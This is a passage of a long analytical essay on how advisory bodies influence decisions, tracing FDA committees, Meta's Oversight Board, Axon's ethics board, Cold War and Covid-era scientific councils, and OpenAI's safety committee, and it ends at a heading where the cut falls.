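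The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because of an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee's vote had been clear, but the FDA based its decision on a different question. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor on the committee, complained in his resignation letter, quoted by NBC New York, that the agency had switched to this procedure at the last minute and on a debatable premise.

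Two neurologists, Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, resigned from the FDA advisory committee over the approval of Aduhelm before Kesselheim did. Knopman did not want to be part of "a sham process", BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval* reported. Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" in a letter to the acting commissioner, which WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval* quotes. The three were a third of the committee's permanent voting members, according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*.

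The approval stood. A month later the FDA narrowed the recommended use to people with mild disease, which was still far from what the committee had wanted. The drug failed for other reasons. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue the drug. Joseph Ross, who co-wrote the 2019 study, had anticipated something like this when he told MedCity News, about selinexor, that evidence too weak for the committee might be too weak for whoever pays. Medicare reviewed aducanumab itself, so the committee's vote was at most one influence on its decision. Still, a public vote can reach others who have their own decisions to make, even when it doesn't sway the agency that asked for it.

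Kesselheim also co-wrote the 2023 study by Daval and colleagues. He is not a neutral observer of the FDA, but the study's figures come from public minutes and approvals, and they show that the agency usually agrees with its committees.

### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

Before he became FDA commissioner in 2025, Marty Makary criticised the agency for approving Covid boosters for teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee, calling this "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Under Makary the FDA consulted its committees much less, holding 14 meetings in 2025 compared with 38 the year before, Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said in September 2025 that he did not think meetings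 on individual drugs were necessary.

The agency also disagreed with its committees more often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the FDA went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Two of the three were approvals of drugs the committee had opposed. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, since at the old rate the FDA would still go against three or more out of seven about 9% of the time.

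Officials gave reasons for holding fewer committee meetings. A spokesman for the health department said that some members had financial conflicts. Another official told reporters that committees were costly and slow and that members "do not do their homework". That official spoke anonymously, at a private press conference held to criticise a company's treatment for Huntington's disease. A committee meeting would have put the agency's criticism and the company's reply on the public record, with the speakers' names.

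The FDA convened what it called expert panels in place of some committees. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports that Daval and Kesselheim argue these panels may violate the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Panel members gave short individual talks, did not vote or answer the agency's questions, and were not screened for conflicts of interest beforehand. Many seemed to have been chosen for their already known views. An appeals court held in 1993 that the Act covers advice from a group but not from a collection of individuals, and Daval and Kesselheim accused the FDA of exploiting this distinction.

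The first panel, in July 2025, discussed the prominent warnings on hormone treatments for menopause. When the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warnings that November, Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. Daval and Kesselheim thought the agency had already decided before it sought advice. Genevieve Kanter, who studies the FDA at the University of Southern California, said FDA-watchers generally agreed that the panels were probably unlawful, but she doubted that anyone had enough at stake to sue.

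No drug application went before an FDA advisory committee for nine months. The last vote before that was 10–1 against a new use for the psychiatric drug Rexulti, and the agency then refused to approve that use. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reported that the agency would resume meetings on 30 April 2026 with two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) reported that by July a new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had restored the routine use of committees and was seeking their views on disputed decisions from Makary's tenure.

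The votes that followed varied. In June, a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In September, a panel supported a blood test for many kinds of cancer but did not want it to replace the screening that medical guidelines recommend (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*).

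July's vote on peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote, was more troubling. A narrow majority recommended letting specialised pharmacies make four of them for individual patients. The FDA had banned this three years earlier over safety concerns, and nobody had rigorously tested the four peptides for these uses. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the result a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Seven members of the panel had ties to peptide businesses. A recorded vote makes advice harder for an official to ignore, but an official who already wants what the panel recommends can also use the vote to justify the decision.

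Control over membership makes that easier. Three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new committee members, a job career staff used to do. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for experts and consumer representatives to fill its vacancies. Two months later its leadership changed again, when Sara Brenner returned as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026). Daval and Kesselheim think the law obliges the agency to hold regular meetings on new drugs, but in practice the committees' role has depended on who is in charge.

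### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has stronger rights than an FDA committee. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts and respond publicly to its broader recommendations within 60 days.

The Oversight Board can choose which cases to review, and Meta sometimes reverses its decision on a post after the Board selects the case but before it rules. The Board publishes these reversals as summary decisions. Meta had already decided these cases once, and the prospect of a public review was enough to make it look again. The reversals are better evidence of influence than any agreement rate, because Meta's position before and after selection is known, but each concerns only one post.

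The Oversight Board's recommendations can change Meta's practices across its platforms. In 2024, for example, Meta accepted the Board's call to label content that AI had created or altered. It later gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government complained that the posts broke local law. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

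The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) finds "implementation or progress" on 74% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board has made to Meta since January 2021. The Board uses its own method and requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented. This is stricter than taking the company's word, but the 74% combines finished work with work that Meta has only begun. The Board also has an interest in appearing influential.

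Meta reported that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. A Meta appendix gives the status of 89 of them in the second half of that year: 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 would take longer, and two would get no further updates. About a quarter of these were complete, which does not contradict the Board's 74% because the 89 are only part of the total, but it does show how broad a category "progress" can be. No outside auditor has settled the matter, and in both counts a clearer notice counts the same as a change in what billions of people may post.

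Events in 2025 exposed the Board's main weakness, its limited reach. Meta had to answer the Board's advice but had no duty to ask for it before changing a policy. In January Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced looser rules on speech, complaining that earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Users could now call gay people mentally ill, for example, and Meta would stop scanning automatically for less severe violations. The Board criticised the overhaul in April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the new rules had applied for more than three months.

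The Board's work has since widened a little. Late in 2025 it agreed to advise on the worldwide expansion of Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, and took its first case about how Meta disables whole accounts.

The Oversight Board's money comes from Meta through a trust. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Because the funding is committed several years ahead, members need not worry that an unwelcome ruling will immediately cut their budget, though they still need Meta to renew it eventually.

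### Advice from the Board's members to AI companies

In July 2026, two Oversight Board members recommended much of this model to frontier AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). They want independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Under their proposal, a company would fund its body irrevocably and appoint members from around the world for fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. The body would control its own membership and judge the company by standards the company cannot change for convenience, such as human rights law. It would distinguish binding decisions from advice, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

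Yoshino and Lemos praised Anthropic for doing more than many of its competitors, but thought it should go further. They complained that the agreement governing its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not public. They also cited a colleague's criticism that nothing enforces the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its model Claude.

Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the model they recommend, although they admitted that the Oversight Board is "far from perfect". The main difficulty with their proposal is finding the AI equivalent of a case. The Board checks an existing post against a written rule and can order Meta to restore it or take it down. A similar body could review complaints about how an AI company's model answered a user in much the same way. Releasing a model that can find flaws in other people's software is different, because someone may use it for an attack before a ruling arrives three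 months later. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight before a catastrophe, which would require a right to see such decisions early. The Board did not have that right when Meta rewrote its rules on speech.

The proposed duty to respond carries over more easily. It takes little effort, works for any kind of decision, and would have required OpenAI to mention AGMAI's request to stop testing instead of leaving it out.

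### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had an AI ethics board with 12 members by most accounts. Like the FDA's committees, the board could only advise. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) still credits it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The members had reason to think well of their own work, but these were commercial decisions that some police customers might not have wanted.

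In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. Knowing that Axon could go ahead regardless, the members also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and they began writing a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a far larger plan than the one the board had considered. It wanted to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with live-streaming cameras. According to Fortune (2022), a drone could ram an attacker if its Taser failed to stop them. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued that the only available response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that this was not good enough.

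The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, and its members pleaded with the company to hold back. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith not to make a public announcement without consulting the board. The board's operating principles required that consultation. On 6 June nine members resigned, including Miles Brundage, later the lead author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels.

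If the board had 12 members, at least one of the nine members must have voted for the original trial or abstained, since only eight had voted against it. The nine wrote that they had accepted an advisory role and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they could not accept its haste in embracing armed drones backed by surveillance. They also objected that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

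Axon paused the project within days. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes the company as saying that it had meant to start a conversation. Smith had told the Associated Press the week before that he was pressing ahead, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, so the company did change its position. The following year, Axon bought a maker of military drones. The purchase does not show that Axon had revived the Taser drone, but the company was clearly still interested in drones after the board members who objected to that one had left.

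### Which devices changed decisions

Resignations probably helped to stop Axon's drone but did nothing to reverse the approval of aducanumab. This may be because Axon lost most of its board at once, while three people left the FDA's committee one after another. It may also be because Axon was giving up an idea that earned no money, whereas the FDA would have had to withdraw an approval that Biogen and its patients were relying on. Smith was also under pressure from the drone's many other critics, but the pause followed the resignations too closely for them to be irrelevant.

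Advisers can resign only once, and they also lose their access when they do. Axon's board had given its members what they called an "unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were considering, and the nine who resigned lost that view. Once its strongest critics have left, a company may find it easier to announce its next plan.

A duty to respond is less dramatic but has a better record. Meta has made many policy changes that the Oversight Board asked for, and the Board checked the evidence that it made them. Meta may already have planned some of these changes. But having to answer each recommendation forces someone at the company to consider it, and gives the Board a statement to hold Meta to. Publishing advice without such a duty has mostly brought publicity. Doctors could read in JAMA why the FDA's advisers opposed aducanumab, but the FDA approved the drug ten weeks later.

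All these mechanisms work only once someone has asked for advice or the advisers have learned of the decision. Axon announced its drones without consulting its board, Meta changed its speech rules before the Oversight Board could comment, and the FDA went nine months without asking an advisory committee to review a drug application. A company's promise to consult its advisers before announcing certain decisions may not be enough. Axon had made that promise, but nobody had the power to delay the drone announcement until the company consulted its board.

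## How governments used and overruled their scientific councils

Presidents and prime ministers can bypass their scientific advisers as easily as Axon bypassed its ethics board, but they leave better records. Government archives open after some decades, and a public inquiry can make ministers testify. Outsiders can therefore trace advice from the scientists to the person who made the decision, which is seldom possible inside a company.

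### Radar, bombing and Churchill's scientist

In 1934 Britain had no reliable way to stop enemy bombers. Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, proposed that a few outside scientists look for one, and their committee first met in January 1935. Its chairman, Henry Tizard, was a chemist who ran Imperial College and had been a test pilot in the First World War. The other members included the physicist Patrick Blackett.

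Wimperis had asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio expert, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt and an assistant calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. In February they detected a bomber this way from a field near Daventry. Tizard's committee backed the idea, and Hugh Dowding, the officer in charge of the Air Ministry's research, found the money. Tizard also persuaded the air force to practise guiding fighters from the ground before it had working radar stations. In 1940 Dowding, by then head of Fighter Command, used the finished system in the Battle of Britain.

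The committee could not order anyone to build anything. Its advice took effect because the official who had asked for it sat on the committee and the officer who controlled the money wanted the result.

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, joined the committee in 1935 after his friend Winston Churchill, then out of office, pressed for his inclusion. He wanted to give higher priority to other ideas, such as dropping small bombs on parachutes in the path of enemy aircraft. The rest of the committee "outnumbered and overruled" him, in the words of The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961), and he took his complaints to Churchill. In 1936 Blackett and another member resigned in protest, and the air minister dissolved the committee and re-formed it without Lindemann.

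Their positions reversed in May 1940, when Churchill became prime minister and Lindemann became his personal adviser. In June Tizard wrongly doubted evidence that German bombers were navigating by radio beams, and resigned as adviser to the air staff. Lindemann also had his own staff, a statistical branch that Churchill had set up under him on returning to government in September 1939 (International Churchill Society, 2022).

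On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a short paper on bombing German cities. Studies of German raids on Britain suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber was likely to drop about 40 tons before it was lost, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Lindemann expected factories to build 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943, which could drop 400,000 tons in total. About 22 million people lived in the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. If half the bombs fell on those towns, they would by this arithmetic make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

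Tizard replied that the estimate was about five times too high. He expected some 7,000 bombers and thought only a quarter of their bombs would hit built-up areas. Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. Neither objection changed the policy. The government asked a judge, John Singleton, to review what bombing could achieve, but his cautious report in May made little difference.

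The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist and recruited scientists for the wartime government, told this story in lectures at Harvard in 1960 and published them as *Science and Government*. *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1960) reported that he checked Lindemann's estimates against the postwar survey and concluded that they were ten times too high. American surveyors estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war, after the Allies had dropped far more than 200,000 tons of bombs on German cities.

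Snow thought Churchill had picked the wrong man, but he also thought any scientist with great power, surrounded only by non-scientists, was "dangerous whoever he is", because nobody nearby could find his mistakes. He warned that secrecy and a love of gadgets impair scientists' judgement. He called government by personal access "court politics" and preferred a committee whose members have to persuade one another.

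Historians and former colleagues of Lindemann have objected to much of this. R. V. Jones, a former student of Lindemann's and the physicist who discovered the German beams, answered Snow in three articles in The Times in April 1961, listed in the Zuckerman Archive's *Correspondence with and concerning C.P. Snow*. Lindemann had supported radar, and his quarrel with Tizard was about what else to fund. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, denies that Churchill gave him absolute power or relied on him alone for science. The dates also count against Snow. On 14 February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann's paper, the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to attack German cities, so the paper defended an existing policy.

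Private access also did some good. In 1941 Lindemann prompted a study of photographs taken by British bombers. It showed that only a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The air force had little reason to investigate this, but Lindemann could have it investigated because he was an outsider with the prime minister's trust.

Despite these objections, a narrower version of Snow's lesson still holds. Lindemann's figures made the bombing of German cities look more promising to Churchill than it was, though they probably did not cause it. Two capable scientists found the error within weeks, but Lindemann did not have to defend his figures to them in front of Churchill.

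### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, and gave it a General Advisory Committee of nine experts appointed by the president. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Commission then asked its advisers whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. Eight of the nine advisers met on 29 and 30 October; the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others.

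The General Advisory Committee (1949) first explained that an atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form. Only building and exploding the device could show whether a design worked. The members thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of success within five years. More deuterium would make the explosion larger, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

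All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment never to make it. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped the United States could limit war by example. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

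The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement that called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their position depend on other countries. They wanted the president to invite the world to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

In the same document, the eight recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material, so none of them was proposing disarmament.

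The Commission usually decided for itself which weapons to develop, after consulting the Defense Department. This time its five members referred the question to President Truman. Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, records that the chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues recommended against the weapon. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted secret talks with Moscow first and, if those failed, development with the Defense Department's agreement. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb in public would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. The commissioners also told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project", while equally distinguished ones opposed it. The physicist Edward Teller was the best known of the bomb's scientific advocates, who also had allies in Congress.

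Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense to advise him, and they met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to a State Department official, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. When told they could, he said there was no choice. Oppenheimer's committee had mainly addressed whether America would be better off with the weapon, and had spent two sentences on Truman's concern, which was what would happen if only the Russians had it.

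Truman announced in the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the Commission would "continue its work" on every kind of atomic weapon, and he counted the hydrogen bomb among them. The wording made a disputed decision sound routine. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman ordered the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and restricted further official statements about it. The advisers had asked him to declassify enough information for an informed public statement, but the restrictions prevented them from explaining their objections publicly.

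The design the committee had considered never worked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the United States exploded a device based on it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled committee had been basically right, although he had been the first director of the laboratory founded to speed up work on the weapon. He argued that America could have waited and still caught up. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. York's claim that waiting was safe is therefore more persuasive than the committee majority's hope that America's example would restrain anyone.

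Oppenheimer stayed on the committee until 1952 and remained a consultant to the Commission afterwards. In December 1953 the government suspended his security clearance. Strauss, who had favoured developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now the Commission's chairman. The charges mostly concerned Oppenheimer's past Communist associations, which officials had known about for years, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the 1954 hearing, a lawyer quoted the committee's words to him. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that when asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, he answered, "No. It opposed the program." The lawyer also produced a letter in which the absent Seaborg had reluctantly favoured going ahead, which weakened Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been unanimous.

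Rabi told the hearing that it was unnecessary because "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The Commission still voted 4–1 to withdraw Oppenheimer's clearance, one day before his consultancy was due to expire. The majority cited his character and associations, and denied that his views on the bomb had counted against him. But the Commission had turned a disagreement over policy into a question of loyalty, which gave other advisers a reason to keep unwelcome opinions to themselves. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

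### The President's Science Advisory Committee

For much of the 1950s, presidents heard about nuclear weapons mainly from the people who made them. In June 1957 Strauss brought Teller and two other physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills, to the White House, where they told President Eisenhower that further tests could produce bombs with almost no fallout. According to a document in the Ford Library on the history of the science adviser's post, the White House's only independent source of scientific advice was a little-known committee in an office that had handled production for the Korean War.

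The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a month Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was its first chairman and Eisenhower's science adviser. In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel say PSAC's main purpose was to check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that government agencies sent to the president. Several hundred scientists served on its specialist panels.

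The committee's influence was greatest in its first years. Killian and his colleagues helped persuade Eisenhower to put space exploration under a new civilian agency, NASA, instead of the armed forces. They also advised him that monitors could detect most nuclear tests. This advice led to a conference of Western and Soviet experts in 1958, and then to a pause in testing. Eisenhower never obtained the complete ban he wanted, and considered this his greatest failure. President Kennedy signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground.

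Kennedy also gave the committee's advice little weight against a political aim. In December 1960 one of its panels estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, and found that science alone could not justify it. The panel was right about the scientific case, but Kennedy announced the goal of a landing five months later because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

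The committee's members advised the president in confidence, which became difficult when they thought he was misleading the public. In March 1968 Richard Garwin, who had served on the committee, and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* why an attacker could defeat the planned ballistic missile defence. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin calls the article a public summary of their work on the committee's panels. Early in 1969 President Nixon asked Congress to fund a new version, Safeguard, and several past and present advisers argued against it. The Senate let Safeguard proceed that August after a 50–50 vote.

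The administration cited its own scientists. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, said that an outside committee had found the Safeguard equipment would do what the Defense Department wanted. Sidney Drell, a member of that committee, replied that Foster had credited the committee with recommendations it had not made. To correct the record, Drell had to speak publicly about confidential advice. *Invoking the Experts*, Primack and von Hippel's chapter on the dispute, opens with this exchange.

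In March 1969 Garwin also led a review of the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that the government was paying Boeing to develop. The panel recommended ending that funding. Nixon continued it and kept the review secret. Garwin, by then back on PSAC, testified to Congress against the aircraft in 1970, using only public information. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the government released the review that summer after opponents of the aircraft had sued.

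Nixon's aides saw this as disloyalty. Garwin's defenders could answer that Congress needed the facts to decide how to spend public money, and that he had revealed no secrets. Both positions are reasonable. A president will confide less in advisers who may campaign against the policy he chooses, but if Garwin had stayed silent, Congress could have voted for the aircraft without knowing that the president's own experts opposed it.

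Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office in January 1973, soon after winning re-election. Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and inherited some of their work, confirms in *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002) that the public dissent over missile defence and the supersonic transport was an immediate reason. In an August 1974 letter now at the Ford Library, the president of the National Academy of Sciences complained to President Ford's counsel that most people who had studied the new arrangements thought them insufficient. Congress established a White House science office by law in 1976, which made it harder for a president to abolish but did not require presidents to consult it.

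### SAGE and "following the science"

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it in a crisis and chooses experts suited to it. Patrick Vallance called its first meeting on Covid-19 for 22 January 2020 and chaired the group with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. It met 105 times over the next two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

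*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* by Hallett (2025), the judge who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of what happened to the councils' advice. Officials sent questions to SAGE and its subgroups. The scientists discussed them, a secretariat wrote up the consensus, and Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, who made decisions with other ministers.

The trouble began with the government's questions to SAGE, some of which were vague while others demanded more detail than the evidence could support. The government also did not make its aims clear. John Edmunds, who modelled epidemics for SAGE, said that the modellers had been slow to study a lockdown in early March because they were unsure that such a radical measure was politically acceptable. Nobody had forbidden the work, but the modellers were guessing what ministers would tolerate, and ministers therefore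 had less evidence about the lockdown they introduced on 23 March.

Writing up a consensus also meant that SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse thought steered ministers towards a narrow set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the practice. He argued that if Whitty and Vallance had given Johnson a range of opinions, Johnson would have asked them which one to believe, and a single scientist would in effect have settled the matter. Snow had the same worry about Lindemann, but Van-Tam used it to argue for consensus. Hallett agreed with Van-Tam on the whole, since the process added at most about two days, but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and to set out options.

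Ministers also struggled to understand the results. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Modellers produced scenarios of what would happen under given assumptions, but politicians and journalists took them for forecasts. In October 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown, and newspapers attacked the modellers when deaths did not reach those levels. James Rubin, who chaired the group on behaviour, said its advice seemed to vanish into "a black hole", and the scientists seldom learned what ministers had done with their work.

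Some of the scientific advice ministers received in the spring was flawed. Vallance admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the first wave precisely with milder measures, the BBC reported. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* still blamed all four of the UK's governments for wasting February. She estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48% of the total. The exact number is doubtful because it depends on modelling an epidemic that did not happen, but infections were growing fast enough for a week to matter greatly.

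The government overruled its advisers more clearly in the autumn. On 21 September SAGE included a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in its list of measures for immediate consideration. The day before, Johnson had met scientists who disagreed with SAGE's approach, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Johnson chose milder restrictions, and England entered a second lockdown on 5 November. Hallett thought a circuit breaker in September might have shortened that lockdown or conceivably avoided it. Seeking a second opinion was sensible, and Hallett treated it as a legitimate source of challenge, but she criticised the government for doing too little, too late.

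Throughout the first wave, ministers told the public they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticised the phrase for implying that scientists had dictated decisions which also depended on economic, social and political judgements, and for suggesting that science gave one settled answer. She concluded that it obscured ministers' responsibility and might have contributed to the abuse and threats that some scientists received.

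Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no such problem, because politicians had considered the advice before deciding. That describes how the government worked, but the public understood the phrase differently. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had seen the phrase's limits by the end of February 2020, but his government kept using it for weeks.

The phrase was harder to challenge because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. Defenders of SAGE told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that nobody could reasonably object to full publication once people understood that advisers do not make the decisions. But the government did not publish its economic advice, so even after May the public could see only one of the considerations ministers had weighed.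 There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury had no model of what a lockdown would cost.

In Northern Ireland, the chief medical officer, Michael McBride, gave medical advice and also helped to manage the health department. The other ministers were supposed to question the department's plans, but they had no medical adviser outside it. McBride said that his professional advice was independent, though he admitted it could look as if he was trying to wear "two hats". Hallett doubted that anyone could separate the roles in practice, and recommended that the post become purely advisory.

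In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) broadly accepted Hallett's recommendations. It promised to refresh its register of experts and to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable. It also reserved the right to withhold advice if publication might cause harm. The government of the day would make that judgement, and it may have its own reasons to hide the advice.

### What recurs

These cases are famous because the advice failed, the executive ignored it or an adviser lost a job. They cannot show how often governments follow their scientists, the way the FDA's voting records can for drugs, but they are better evidence of how advice loses its influence.

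Each executive had more than one expert to choose from. This was often useful, since PSAC began as a rival to the weapons laboratories. It did harm when rival experts did not have to answer each other in front of the person deciding. Truman received the General Advisory Committee's report, but none of its members attended the seven-minute meeting.

Advisers ran into trouble whether they interpreted their question broadly or narrowly. Oppenheimer's committee went beyond physics into morality and diplomacy, where generals and senators felt entitled to disagree. SAGE kept to science, and ministers then presented its advice as if it covered everything. Whether scientists can separate facts from values is disputed, but a committee can at least state which conclusions rest on evidence and which on value judgments. Oppenheimer's committee did this fairly well by putting its technical findings and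 its recommendations in separate parts of its report.

Advisers who spoke publicly were most effective when someone other than the executive could decide the matter. Garwin could not change Nixon's mind about the supersonic transport, but Congress controlled its funding. Oppenheimer had no similar audience in 1950, because the arguments about the hydrogen bomb were secret and the leading members of Congress on atomic matters already favoured building it.

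Advisers who lost their positions had not always been wrong. Tizard made a technical mistake just before he resigned in 1940, but Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving advice that York later defended, and Nixon closed PSAC after Congress had agreed with Garwin about the aircraft. SAGE's chairmen can exclude a scientist by not inviting them to the next meeting. That leaves no public record of a dismissal, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if a government began to avoid its critics.

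## Committees and trusts that can stop an AI company

President Nixon could close his science committee because its only power came from a president's willingness to consult it. Some bodies at AI companies have powers of their own. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can hold back a model that the chief executive wants to release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company chooses directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Axon's ethics board and Britain's SAGE had no such powers. But these powers help only if the people who hold them learn of a danger in time and can resist pressure from employees and investors who want to go ahead.

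### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

When OpenAI Group has a new model, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and engineers carry out the decision. Before the launch, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can ask for more data, demand another safeguard or halt the release. It might do so if it thinks the tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen were inadequate, even if the Safety Advisory Group is satisfied and the chief executive has approved the model.

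At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, one of its four members was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. That September OpenAI re-formed it without Altman and gave it the power to delay a launch. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model it released that month.

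### The agreements with Delaware and California

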